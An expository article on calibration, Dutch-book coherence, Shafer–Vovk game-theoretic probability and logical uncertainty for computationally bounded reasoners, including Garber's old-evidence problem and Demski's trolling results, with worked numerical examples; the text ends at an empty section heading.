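# Calibration and probability when the reasoner or the adversary has limited computing power

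## What do calibration, coherence and a betting game mean?

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. It might assign 0.7 to rain tomorrow, or 0.5 to the claim that some far-off digit of pi is odd. Such forecasts are hard to judge because neither outcome contradicts a forecast of 0.7. Statistics and philosophy offer two main ways to address this. In the Bayesian account, forecasts are a person's degrees of belief. They must obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule, which determines how far each new piece of evidence should move them. In the game-based account, forecasts are good if an opponent can neither win much money by betting against them nor discredit them with a test.

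Both accounts originally assumed players with unlimited computing power. The ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of every belief, and the opponent in the game may use strategies that no computer could carry out. People and programs can do only a limited amount of computation, and several classical results change when one of the players is limited too. Here, Forecaster is the reasoner who states the probabilities. Adversary is whoever the forecasts must withstand: Nature, who picks the outcomes; a bettor, who bets against the forecasts; or a tester, who passes or fails them.

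### Calibration

Forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on about a fraction *p* of the occasions when Forecaster gives it probability *p*. Here is an invented record of ten days, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

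Forecaster said 0.8 on five days, and rain fell on three of them, a frequency of 0.6. On the five days with a forecast of 0.2, rain fell once, which matches the forecast exactly. The *calibration score* used in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, with each forecast weighted by how often it occurs. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, each covering half the days, so the score is ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0 = 0.02. A perfect score is 0. Ten days prove little, because even if the true chance of rain were 0.8 on each of the five days with that forecast, three or fewer would be wet about one time in four.

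The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) starts from the average absolute gap instead, which here is 0.1. Foster and Hart show that the squared version shrinks to zero exactly when the absolute version does, so the choice hardly matters in the long run. Their *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends this to calibration scores built on any proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that is lowest on average for honest probabilities.

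The grouping of days matters more. Suppose Forecaster had written 0.801, 0.802, 0.803, 0.804 and 0.805 instead of the five forecasts of 0.8. Each of those days would then be its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the score would rise from 0.02 to about 0.14 although the forecasts had barely changed. Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a measure of calibration should have, including stability under small changes, and report that no known measure has all four.

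Calibration is useful because it lets people who act on forecasts predict the total loss from their choices. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 1 and going without it on a wet day is a loss of 3, so carrying it is the better choice whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. Someone who applied this rule to the ten days above would carry the umbrella on the 0.8 days and expect a total loss of 4. The actual loss is 5, because two of those days were dry and the forecasts implied only one would be. If Forecaster had said 0.6 instead of 0.8, the person would have made the same choices and correctly expected a loss of 5. Höltgen proves that, in general, if forecasts are calibrated on each set of occasions with the same payoffs, the expected total payoff equals the actual total.

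A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Rain fell on four of the ten days, so a forecaster who said 0.4 every morning would have a calibration score of 0, better than the forecaster in the table. The umbrella's owner would carry it every day and correctly expect a cost of 6, but would make worse decisions than with the table's forecasts. The *Brier score*, the average squared distance between each forecast and what happened, ranks the two forecasters the other way, with 0.22 for the one in the table and 0.24 for the constant one (lower is better). Foster and Hart use the fact that this score is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement score*, the average variance of outcomes within each group of days. The sum is 0.02 + 0.20 for the table and 0 + 0.24 for the constant forecaster.

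Foster and Hart give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 1 and 0, while another says 0.5 every day. After any even number of days, both have a calibration score of 0. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration, especially because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can always be calibrated.

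### Coherence and the Dutch book

Calibration compares forecasts with events, while coherence concerns how forecasts relate to one another. A set of probabilities is coherent if it satisfies the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three of these laws: no probability is negative, a tautology has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

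A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the stated probabilities, that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose Forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain:

- For a ticket worth 1 if it rains, Forecaster pays 0.60.
- For a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry, Forecaster pays 0.50.

Exactly one ticket pays, so Forecaster has spent 1.10 to receive 1. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookie would profit by buying both tickets instead of selling them. The Dutch book theorem generalises this by showing that some set of bets guarantees a loss for anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose probabilities obey the laws. Without the converse, the theorem would not be an argument for coherence, because coherent people might be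 just as exploitable.

Even with both theorems, the argument has gaps. A forecaster can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookie, and a foolish bookie might take the wrong side of every bet and give an incoherent forecaster a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who began this line of argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and that interpretation holds up better against these objections. The forecaster above has valued a guaranteed payoff of 1 at 1.10, which is a mistake whether or not a bookie exploits it.

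Coherence is a weak requirement. A forecaster in a desert who gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain every morning is coherent. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) therefore adds a stronger property, agreement with reality. Forecasts lack this property when an opponent who bets against them makes a substantial gain without ever being able to lose more than a tiny amount. The desert forecaster fails this test within days of someone starting to bet.

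### The forecasting game

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk turned that idea into a foundation for probability theory. In the version that Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, describes, a bettor whom they call Skeptic starts with a capital of 1, and every round goes as follows:

1. Forecaster announces a probability *p*.
2. The bettor buys *s* tickets at price *p*, each worth 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A negative *s* means selling.
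3. Nature (Reality, in their terms) reveals *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.
4. The bettor's capital changes by *s*(*y* − *p*).

Each player sees the others' moves. The only restriction on the bettor is that their capital must never fall below zero, whatever Nature does. A bettor with capital *K* can therefore buy at most *K*/*p* tickets or sell at most *K*/(1 − *p*). In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer interpret the capital as a running measure of how badly Forecaster has done.

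In the ten-day example, a bettor who thinks the forecasts of 0.8 are too high can sell one ticket per unit of capital on the days with that forecast and not bet on the others. Each dry day with a bet multiplies the capital by 1.8 and each wet one by 0.8, so three wet days and two dry ones multiply it by 0.8³ × 1.8² ≈ 1.66. This is weak evidence against the forecasts, as it should be after so few days. If the same proportions held for 200 days, the capital would grow to about 25,000 times its starting value. A bettor who suspects an error but doesn't know its direction can split the starting capital equally between two accounts, one for each direction, and end with at least half of what putting it all in the better direction would have produced.

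Vovk and colleagues show in general how such bets enforce agreement between forecasts and frequencies. In each round, the bettor buys tickets numbering a small fraction ε of current capital. Starting from 1, the capital after *n* rounds is the product of the factors 1 + ε(*y* − *p*). They take logarithms and use the inequality ln(1 + *t*) ≥ *t* − *t*² for *t* between −½ and ½ to show that if the capital is at most *C*, the average of *y* − *p* is at most ε + ln *C*/(ε*n*). For example, if ε = 0.02 and the bettor has no more than 100 after 10,000 rounds, the forecaster has underestimated the event by at most about 0.043 on average. To test calibration at 0.8, the bettor plays the same strategy only on rounds where the forecast is close to 0.8.

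Calibration therefore protects Forecaster against bettors who look only at the forecasts, but the game also allows bettors who use other information. If it rains every other day and Forecaster always says 0.5, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet a bettor who has noticed the pattern can double their money each day by staking all of it, turning 1 into 1,024 in ten days. In Shafer and Vovk's method of *defensive forecasting*, Forecaster chooses each forecast so that a given bettor cannot profit.

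### Probability as a price

Shafer and Vovk also use the game to define probability. The *upper probability* of an event is the smallest number α for which a bettor who starts with 1 has a strategy that never risks debt and ends with at least 1/α if the event happens (strictly the infimum, since there may be no smallest number). Suppose the event is that Forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1 or less three days running and it rains on all three. A bettor who stakes everything on rain each day multiplies the capital at least tenfold each time, so the upper probability is 1/1,000. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) explains the same quantity as a selling price, the lowest at which the bettor could sell a promise to pay 1 if the event happens and be sure of covering it by betting against Forecaster.

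The probability is called "upper" because the prices may not determine a single value. The lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability that it does not happen. Before Forecaster has given any forecast for tomorrow, for example, the bettor cannot guarantee a profit if it rains or if it stays dry. Rain then has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0.

A rule that Shafer traces to Jacob Bernoulli and Augustin Cournot connects these numbers with the world. Under this rule, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. In the game, we therefore expect that a bettor who never risks bankruptcy will not multiply the capital by a large factor, and if the bettor does, the forecasts were bad.

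Textbooks begin with Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out. The axioms start from the set of all possible outcomes and assign a probability to each part of it, much as geometry assigns areas to shapes. Forecasting which of ten days will be wet and which dry then takes 1,023 separate numbers, one fewer than the number of possible sequences. Thirty days take more than a billion. Vovk calls such a forecast unrealistic over long periods because it needs so many numbers. In Shafer's game, Forecaster names one number a day, the price of a bet, and never has to say what that price would have been if earlier days had gone differently.

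The two definitions agree wherever both apply, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If Forecaster's prices all come from one such measure, the bettor's chance of ever multiplying the capital by 1/ε is at most ε. Conversely, for every event of probability ε or less, the bettor has a strategy that multiplies the capital by 1/ε if the event happens.

The Bayesian reading of probability uses Kolmogorov's mathematics but interprets the numbers as a particular person's degrees of belief. In the game, nobody has to believe the prices, which may come from a program or, as in one of Shafer's applications, from a stock exchange. Nature doesn't have to behave randomly either. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, stresses that Nature may watch the other players and respond to them, or follow no strategy at all. Because the game allows all this, the verdict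 on Forecaster depends on who bets. Bad forecasts go undetected if no bettor can find the strategy that would expose them, and finding it can depend on the bettor's computing power.

### Computable and efficient

A question is *computable* if some program always halts with the right answer, even if the calculation would outlast the universe. Some questions are not computable. For example, no program can decide, for every sentence of formal logic, whether it is a logical truth.

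The stricter threshold is *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the threshold by comparing Euclid's algorithm with trial division, two ways to find out whether two numbers share a factor. For 100-digit numbers, Euclid's algorithm, which takes repeated remainders, needs about 500 divisions at most. Trial division, which tries every candidate divisor in turn, can need as many as 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, and every further digit multiplies the work by ten. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "efficient", but an imperfect one, because a program whose number of steps is the hundredth power of its input length runs in polynomial time and is still too slow to be useful. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers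 Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the line between efficient and inefficient computation matters in its own right in philosophical debates about induction and about what else a person knows by knowing some facts.

### Which player is limited

Suppose Forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to each of a series of claims that a certain very distant digit of pi is odd. A bettor with time to calculate the digits can double their capital every round, multiplying it by more than a million after twenty rounds. A bettor who must decide within a second has no known way to profit from the same forecasts. Logical induction, a theory of forecasts about mathematics, also relies on limiting the bettors' computing time, since the traders who bet against its forecasts are programs that run in polynomial time.

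Vovk notes that a forecaster with limited computing resources may change a probability without observing anything new, merely by working further on old information. Bayes' rule does not cover such changes. With a little more time, Forecaster might move from 0.5 to another probability for a digit, and with enough time it would say 0 or 1 for each digit.

Nature's powers matter too. A. P. Dawid described a Nature who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half, so every forecast is on the wrong side of one half. If Nature hears the forecast first, as in the game above, it only has to compare the forecast with one half. If Nature has to fix the whole sequence beforehand, it must predict Forecaster's forecasts, which takes about as much computing as Forecaster does, so a weaker Nature could not do this.

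Unlike a bettor, who must commit money before each outcome, a tester judges a finished record. Gopalan and Hu describe calibration in these terms by imagining that each real outcome is replaced with a simulated one, drawn with the probability that Forecaster stated. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if the pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution as before. A program for telling the real outcomes from the simulated ones is called a *distinguisher*. One way to define approximate calibration is to restrict the distinguishers to some family and measure how well the best of them does.

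Ville's theorem makes tests and bets interchangeable when computing power is unlimited. For any test that good forecasts would rarely fail, some bettor grows rich whenever the forecasts fail it. The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the bettor needs. The obvious strategy keeps the bettor's capital proportional to the current probability that the forecasts will fail. With thirty rounds to go, computing that probability directly means adding up more than a billion possible futures, even if the test itself takes only seconds. Shafer and Vovk found explicit strategies that a computer can follow for the classical laws of probability, such as the law of large numbers. For other tests, whether a bettor with limited time can do as well as the tester has to be proved case by case.

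## Why does Bayesian coherence break down when the uncertainty is about logic?

Nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) observes that it is still natural to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. In an example from *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017), someone who learned only that the digit is odd would move to 1/5 for each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. These numbers behave like ordinary probabilities, but the definition of pi already determines the digit, and people are uncertain only because they lack the time to compute it.

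Mathematicians hold similar opinions about open conjectures. P versus NP, for example, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Many researchers are fairly confident that the answer is no. A proof either way would follow from what mathematicians already accept, without any new observation of the world. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

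Kurt Gödel thought one could sometimes estimate the probability of a mathematical claim. His example, which MacFie quotes, is the claim that for every *n* at least one digit of pi between the *n*-th and the *n*²-th is not 0. Gödel wrote that its probability approaches 1 as one checks larger and larger *n*. George Boolos wondered at which *n* it would pass 0.999. The laws of probability don't determine this *n*, and if the claim is provable, they rule out the gradual rise Gödel described.

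### Certainty about every theorem

Suppose the digit is in fact 7. Let *D* be the claim that it is 7, and let *A* be the axioms of arithmetic that a proof of *D* would use. *A* and not-*D* cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is P(*A*) + P(not-*D*), which cannot exceed 1. If a reasoner is certain of the axioms, then P(*A*) = 1, so P(not-*D*) must be 0 and P(*D*) must be 1.

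The same argument works for any theorem. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of everything that follows from them, whether or not anyone has found the proof. This assumption is called *logical omniscience*. The ten probabilities of 1/10 add up to 1, so they are consistent with one another, but the reasoner's certainty about arithmetic requires one of them to be 1 and the other nine to be 0.

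A coherent reasoner must assign probability 1 to P ≠ NP if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it. A probability of 0.95 would be coherent only if the axioms did neither. But a mathematician who is 95% sure that P ≠ NP usually means that a proof probably exists and nobody has found it.

A theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman equates coherent probabilities with a distribution over *models*, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can be unsure which model is the right one, but can't be unsure about the digit of pi, because it is the same in all of them.

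Under Bayesian theory, someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds can still be fully rational, but someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above one million counts as irrational. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls this double standard absurd.

### No program can be coherent about arithmetic

Even if we accept omniscience as an ideal, no machine can meet it for all of arithmetic, however long it runs. The digits of pi are an easier case, because a program can calculate each one in turn, given enough time.

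Suppose some program could calculate Forecaster's probability for any sentence of arithmetic to any desired accuracy. Then one could write another program, *D*, that refers to its own code and works as follows:

1. *D* calculates, to within 0.1, Forecaster's probability for the sentence "*D* prints 0".
2. If the result is below 0.5, *D* prints 0. Otherwise it prints 1.

Either way, *D* halts, and the record of its run amounts to a proof of what it printed. If *D* prints 0, the sentence is a theorem and Forecaster has given it less than 0.6. If *D* prints 1, the sentence is refutable and Forecaster has given it at least 0.4. So no computable probabilities can be coherent and also give every theorem probability 1. *D* makes the sentence true exactly when its forecast is low, as Dawid's Nature did with the weather. The argument works because theorems and refutable sentences are *recursively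 inseparable*, meaning that no program that always halts can answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence.

How far out of reach are the coherent probabilities, then? Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give a precise answer. The program in their title is Hilary Putnam's. Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for empirical science and with probabilities that a learning machine could use. The most developed attempt is a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It takes the language of arithmetic and adds a few empirical symbols, such as one for "it rains on day *n*". The empirical symbols can apply to different things in different possible worlds, while the numbers stay the same in all of them. Probabilities obey three axioms:

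- A sentence that is true in every such world has probability 1.
- If two sentences are never true together, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to *n* has it.

The last of these, the *Gaifman condition*, requires the probability that it ever rains to equal the limit of the probabilities that it rains within the first *n* days.

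Because the numbers never vary, the first axiom gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including those that nobody could prove from the usual axioms. Mercier and colleagues show that such probabilities are not even definable in arithmetic, meaning that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks them out. Definability requires much less than computability, since a formula can quantify over infinitely many cases that no program could finish checking. A formula for the probabilities would also give a formula for "has probability 1", which for sentences of arithmetic is the same as "is true", and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth.

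Gaifman and Snir knew of this and proposed a way around it. Each of their priors is determined by the probabilities it gives to simple empirical sentences, those without "for all" or "there is", so they counted a prior as definable if its values on these sentences are definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition covers only sentences with no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, although the purpose of adding arithmetic was to assign probabilities to richer claims.

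They trace the problem to the assumption that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only objects in every world. The assumption is natural if you think "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Together with the first two axioms, it implies the Gaifman condition, which causes the problem even without the assumption. Suppose the worlds include every model of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, so that some worlds contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Take a sentence of the form "some number has this property", where a program can check the property. If the sentence is true, it is provable and has probability 1. If it is false, the axioms disprove it for each ordinary number separately, so the probability that any number in a finite list has the property is 0. The Gaifman condition makes the probability of the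 whole sentence the limit of these probabilities, which is also 0. The same reasoning applies to each further layer of "for all" and "there is", until every truth has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0.

Without the Gaifman condition, a reasoner can be certain of every instance of a general claim and still assign the claim itself a probability of only 0.8. This can happen because arithmetic proves of each number separately that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that no number does.

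Mercier and colleagues accept that tradeoff. In their weaker system, the reasoner must give probability 1 only to sentences that Peano arithmetic proves, and must add the probabilities of two sentences only when Peano arithmetic proves them incompatible. Such probabilities are definable. One way is to go through all sentences in order, accept each unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, and assign 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest. Mixing several such lists that start from different empirical assumptions gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that respond to evidence.

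Coherent probabilities that assign 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic are still not computable. If they were, a program could go through all sentences in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that everything chosen so far had positive joint probability. This would produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do, by Gödel's theorem. Nor can a program compute lower bounds that converge to the probabilities, because subtracting a lower bound for not-*S* from 1 gives an upper bound for *S*, and the two bounds together would make the probabilities computable.

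The right probability can still be *limit computable*, meaning that a program can output guesses that eventually settle on it, but with no indication of when they have. The program might give 0.9, then 0.2 for a trillion steps, then 0.7. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite reasoners such a probability is as useless as one that no formula defines.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

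Assuming logical omniscience also causes trouble in empirical science. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, shifts over time, and by the mid-nineteenth century astronomers knew they could not explain part of the shift. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. He and other physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to forbid this. Write *T* for the theory and *e* for the evidence. Everyone already knew *e*, so P(*e*) = 1, and therefore P(*e* | *T*) = 1 too. Bayes' rule then gives

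P(*T* | *e*) = P(*e* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*e*) = P(*T*).

Evidence that is already known cannot raise the probability of a new theory. This is the *problem of old evidence*.

Garber divides the problem of old evidence in two. The first question is why the shift in Mercury's perihelion still counts as evidence for relativity today, when hearing of it changes nobody's confidence in the theory. Garber thinks a counterfactual can answer this, because the shift would have raised our confidence if we hadn't already known about it. The second question is why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, and a counterfactual cannot explain an actual change. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that the theory entails the shift. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as the theory came to mind.

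I. J. Good had earlier proposed a way to represent such discoveries, with what he called evolving probabilities. On learning that a hypothesis *h* entails *e*, the reasoner raises P(*e* | *h*) to 1 and then adjusts everything else to restore coherence as far as possible. Coherence becomes a goal to work towards, where before it was a condition that a rational person meets at all times. Garber could live with that, but objects that the rule gives almost no guidance. Suppose a reasoner starts with these probabilities for a prediction that nobody has yet checked:

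| | *e* | not-*e* |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| not-*h* | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Discovering that *h* entails *e* reduces the top right cell to 0, so its 0.2 must move to other cells. If all of it moves to the top left, P(*h*) stays at 0.4. If it spreads over the other three cells in proportion to their probabilities, P(*h*) falls to 0.25. A reasoner could also shift some probability up from the bottom row, which would raise P(*h*). All three updates satisfy Good's rule. In the Mercury case, the rule adds no constraint, because P(*e*) = 1 already forces P(*e* | *h*) to 1.

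Garber's solution keeps Bayes' rule but also assigns probabilities to logical claims such as "*h* entails *e*". The reasoner treats such a claim as a single proposition, without analyzing its parts, so it may have a probability below 1 even when it is true. Learning it is then ordinary conditioning. David Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the area of a ring, but not that the formula reproduces it. If the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this check is 0.1, the probability that it is right rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

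This account of how people reason is convincing, but the formal theory is less secure. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, says that Garber only partly succeeded in proving that the discovery must raise the probability of *h*, and that John Earman later completed the proof. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, extended the approach to theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

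Howson has more basic complaints. One, which he takes from Ellery Eells, is that Garber's reasoner suffers from "selective blindness". It can be certain of a simple tautology of the form "if *U* then *V*" and yet doubt "*H* entails *E*" when *H* and *E* have exactly the same forms as *U* and *V*. Its probabilities are coherent only if we ignore what the propositions mean. Howson also points out that an entailment becomes a truth of arithmetic once sentences are encoded as numbers, and he finds it bizarre that such a truth could confirm a theory of gravity. This complaint seems weaker to me, since what a theory predicts is a mathematical fact about it that scientists have to discover.

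Howson's main objection is that physicists said the shift in Mercury's perihelion itself confirmed relativity, and Garber's account implies they were mistaken. Howson prefers an older, objective form of Bayesianism, which measures probabilities relative to background information that excludes the shift. The shift was certain given relativity and extremely unlikely given the rival theory, so it multiplies the odds on relativity by a large factor. On this view, discovering that relativity entails the shift raised Einstein's confidence but was not evidence for the theory, just as a drug might have raised his confidence without being evidence.

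Howson's calculation shows how strongly the perihelion supports relativity once the entailment is known. He presents it as the reasoning of an ideally equipped Bayesian robot that someone has told about the entailment, and he doubts that Einstein reasoned this way. The calculation does not determine how confident Einstein should have been the week before he finished the derivation. It also cannot help with the digit of pi, because that case involves no empirical evidence.

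### Steering a Bayesian with true theorems

Garber's proposal is an instance of a more general plan, in which Forecaster starts with a computable prior that respects only simple logical relations, those that depend on "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Whenever someone proves a theorem, Forecaster conditions on it, which gives it probability 1 from then on. One might hope that all the other probabilities gradually settle on coherent values.

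Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that if Adversary chooses which theorem Forecaster hears next, Adversary can push the probability of any sentence that is not yet certain as high or as low as desired, without ever stating a falsehood. Demski calls this trolling. The proof assumes only that the prior is computable, is coherent for simple logical relations between sentences, and gives no theorem probability 0. Demski credits the core of the proof to Scott Garrabrant.

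Suppose Forecaster gives a sentence *x* probability 0.5. To lower it, Adversary looks for a theorem *t* that Forecaster has not recognised as one and whose probability given *x* is at most one half. Such a theorem always exists. If every theorem had a probability above one half given *x*, every refutable sentence would have one below it, and comparing these probabilities with one half would separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. If P(*t* | *x*) is exactly one half, "*x* and *t*" and "*x* and not-*t*" each have probability 0.25, and not-*x* has 0.5. Adversary now proves "if *x* then *t*", which is a theorem because *t* is. Conditioning on it eliminates "*x* and not-*t*", so the probability of *x* drops to 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and its odds go from 1 : 1 to 1 : 2. Ten such steps bring the odds to 1 : 1,024. Adversary can raise the probability of *x* by doing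 the same to not-*x*.

Mathematicians can also lose confidence in a statement because of what it implies. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. People who learn this may reasonably doubt the axiom because the consequence looks false. In Demski's construction, *x* loses credibility for implying *t*, which is true but which Forecaster hasn't proved yet. If Forecaster then learned *t*, and *t* had originally been independent of *x*, the probability of *x* would return to 0.5. Adversary avoids this by not revealing *t* and moving on to another theorem.

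If *x* is undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it, Adversary can keep its probability swinging between values near 0 and near 1 forever. That may not matter much, since nobody will ever settle a bet on *x*. But Adversary can manipulate the probability of a provable sentence just as easily until the proof appears, so Forecaster can be almost certain of a falsehood even when everything it has heard is true.

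It also does not help to condition on "arithmetic proves that *x* implies *t*", which is closer to what Garber had in mind. Demski proves a similar theorem for reasoners who condition on such statements and accept that whatever arithmetic proves is true. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called that way of modelling a bounded reasoner highly questionable, but the simpler version of the theorem does not depend on it.

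Demski's *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* finds that Forecaster can't defend itself by taking account of where the theorems come from. The defence is a natural one. If someone shows you only the blue balls from a pit, you don't conclude that most of the balls are blue. Likewise, if Forecaster expected Adversary's next theorem, hearing it would change little. But the defence fails even against an Adversary that simply lists the theorems *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, and proves "if *x* then *t*₁", "if *x* then *t*₂" and so on in turn. The probability of *x* then falls to 0 unless Forecaster's prior gave a positive probability to *x* and all the theorems of arithmetic being true together, and no computable prior can do that.

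Adversary here can be a simple program that presents theorems in a fixed order, and Forecaster can have far more computing power and still lose. The exception is a Forecaster that proves each theorem before Adversary presents it, without letting Adversary influence the order of its own search. Demski's deeper worry is that a reasoner proving theorems for itself also proves them in some order, and a bad order would mislead it as effectively as a hostile teacher would.

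### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists trolling. Every sentence *S* gets a positive weight μ(*S*), and the weights add up to 1. Forecaster imagines that Nature draws sentences at random according to these weights and announces them one at a time, skipping any that contradicts earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. The probability of *S* is the chance that Nature eventually announces it. When someone proves a theorem, Forecaster conditions on Nature having announced that sentence next, which is more specific than the sentence being true.

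With this extra detail, the probability of an undecided *S* always stays between μ(*S*) and 1 − μ(not-*S*), because whatever Nature has announced so far, the next sentence has a chance of at least μ(*S*) of being *S* and at least μ(not-*S*) of being not-*S*. The probability also converges to a value that depends only on which sentences Nature eventually announces, not on their order. If Nature eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting probabilities are fully coherent. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because Forecaster becomes coherent only in the limit, and the proof puts no bound on how long convergence takes.

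This protection is weak in practice. If *S* and not-*S* each have weight 0.001, Adversary can still hope to move the probability anywhere between 0.001 and 0.999. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 1,000 sentences can have a weight that large. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that, for any margin, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can be moved to within that margin of both 0 and 1.

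The prior also learns very little. It assumes that Nature draws from the same fixed weights forever, so a long run of announcements of one kind never leads it to expect more of that kind. After a million digits of pi, about a tenth of them 7s, its probability that the next digit is 7 does not tend to move towards 1/10. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to add learning by letting the prior pick up regularities, represented as programs that accept or reject lists of sentences. In an update, Appel admits a gap in the argument, since a rule that has held so far can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation. Appel also notes that Eisenstat's version never tolerates a contradiction in "and", "or" and "not", so it cannot be uncertain about a long logical puzzle built from those words, although people plainly are. Checking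 for such contradictions is also slow, which was already a problem for Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal for more realistic Bayesians.

### Is a bounded reasoner just approximating Bayes?

Many Bayesians would say that these problems don't undermine the ideal of a logically omniscient reasoner. Like the frictionless plane in physics, it is a standard that real reasoners approach as closely as their resources allow. On this view, someone who discovers a new consequence of a theory is just correcting an earlier miscalculation.

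This works well in much of statistics. A statistician who estimates a Bayesian answer by simulation usually knows roughly how fast the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. There is no such rate for arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues argue that limit-computable probabilities lack the information about convergence speed that makes large-sample methods trustworthy. MacFie adds that a prior no program can compute cannot be the right compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation.

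Even where the ideal forecast is computable, it gives a bounded reasoner little guidance. The ideal forecast for "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 7" is 0 or 1. If it is 1, a forecast of 0.3 is closer than 0.1, and if it is 0, a forecast of 0 is closer than either. So a reasoner who doesn't know the digit can't justify saying 0.1 by its closeness to the ideal. MacFie concludes that it makes no sense to assess uncertainty about a single mathematical question, because the best answer is always the truth, and a program can have that answer built in by luck.

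The comparison becomes informative over many questions. If one in ten of the distant digits of pi is a 7, a forecaster who always says 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.10 for one who always says 0 and 0.13 for one who always says 0.3. The forecast of 0.1 scores best because it is calibrated to the frequency of 7s, and coherence with the axioms of arithmetic plays no part. The best forecast depends on which questions one groups together. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit belongs both to the distant digits of pi and to the digits at positions that are powers of ten, and nobody has proved that 7s are equally common in both groups.

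## How does coherence change when the bookie is limited?

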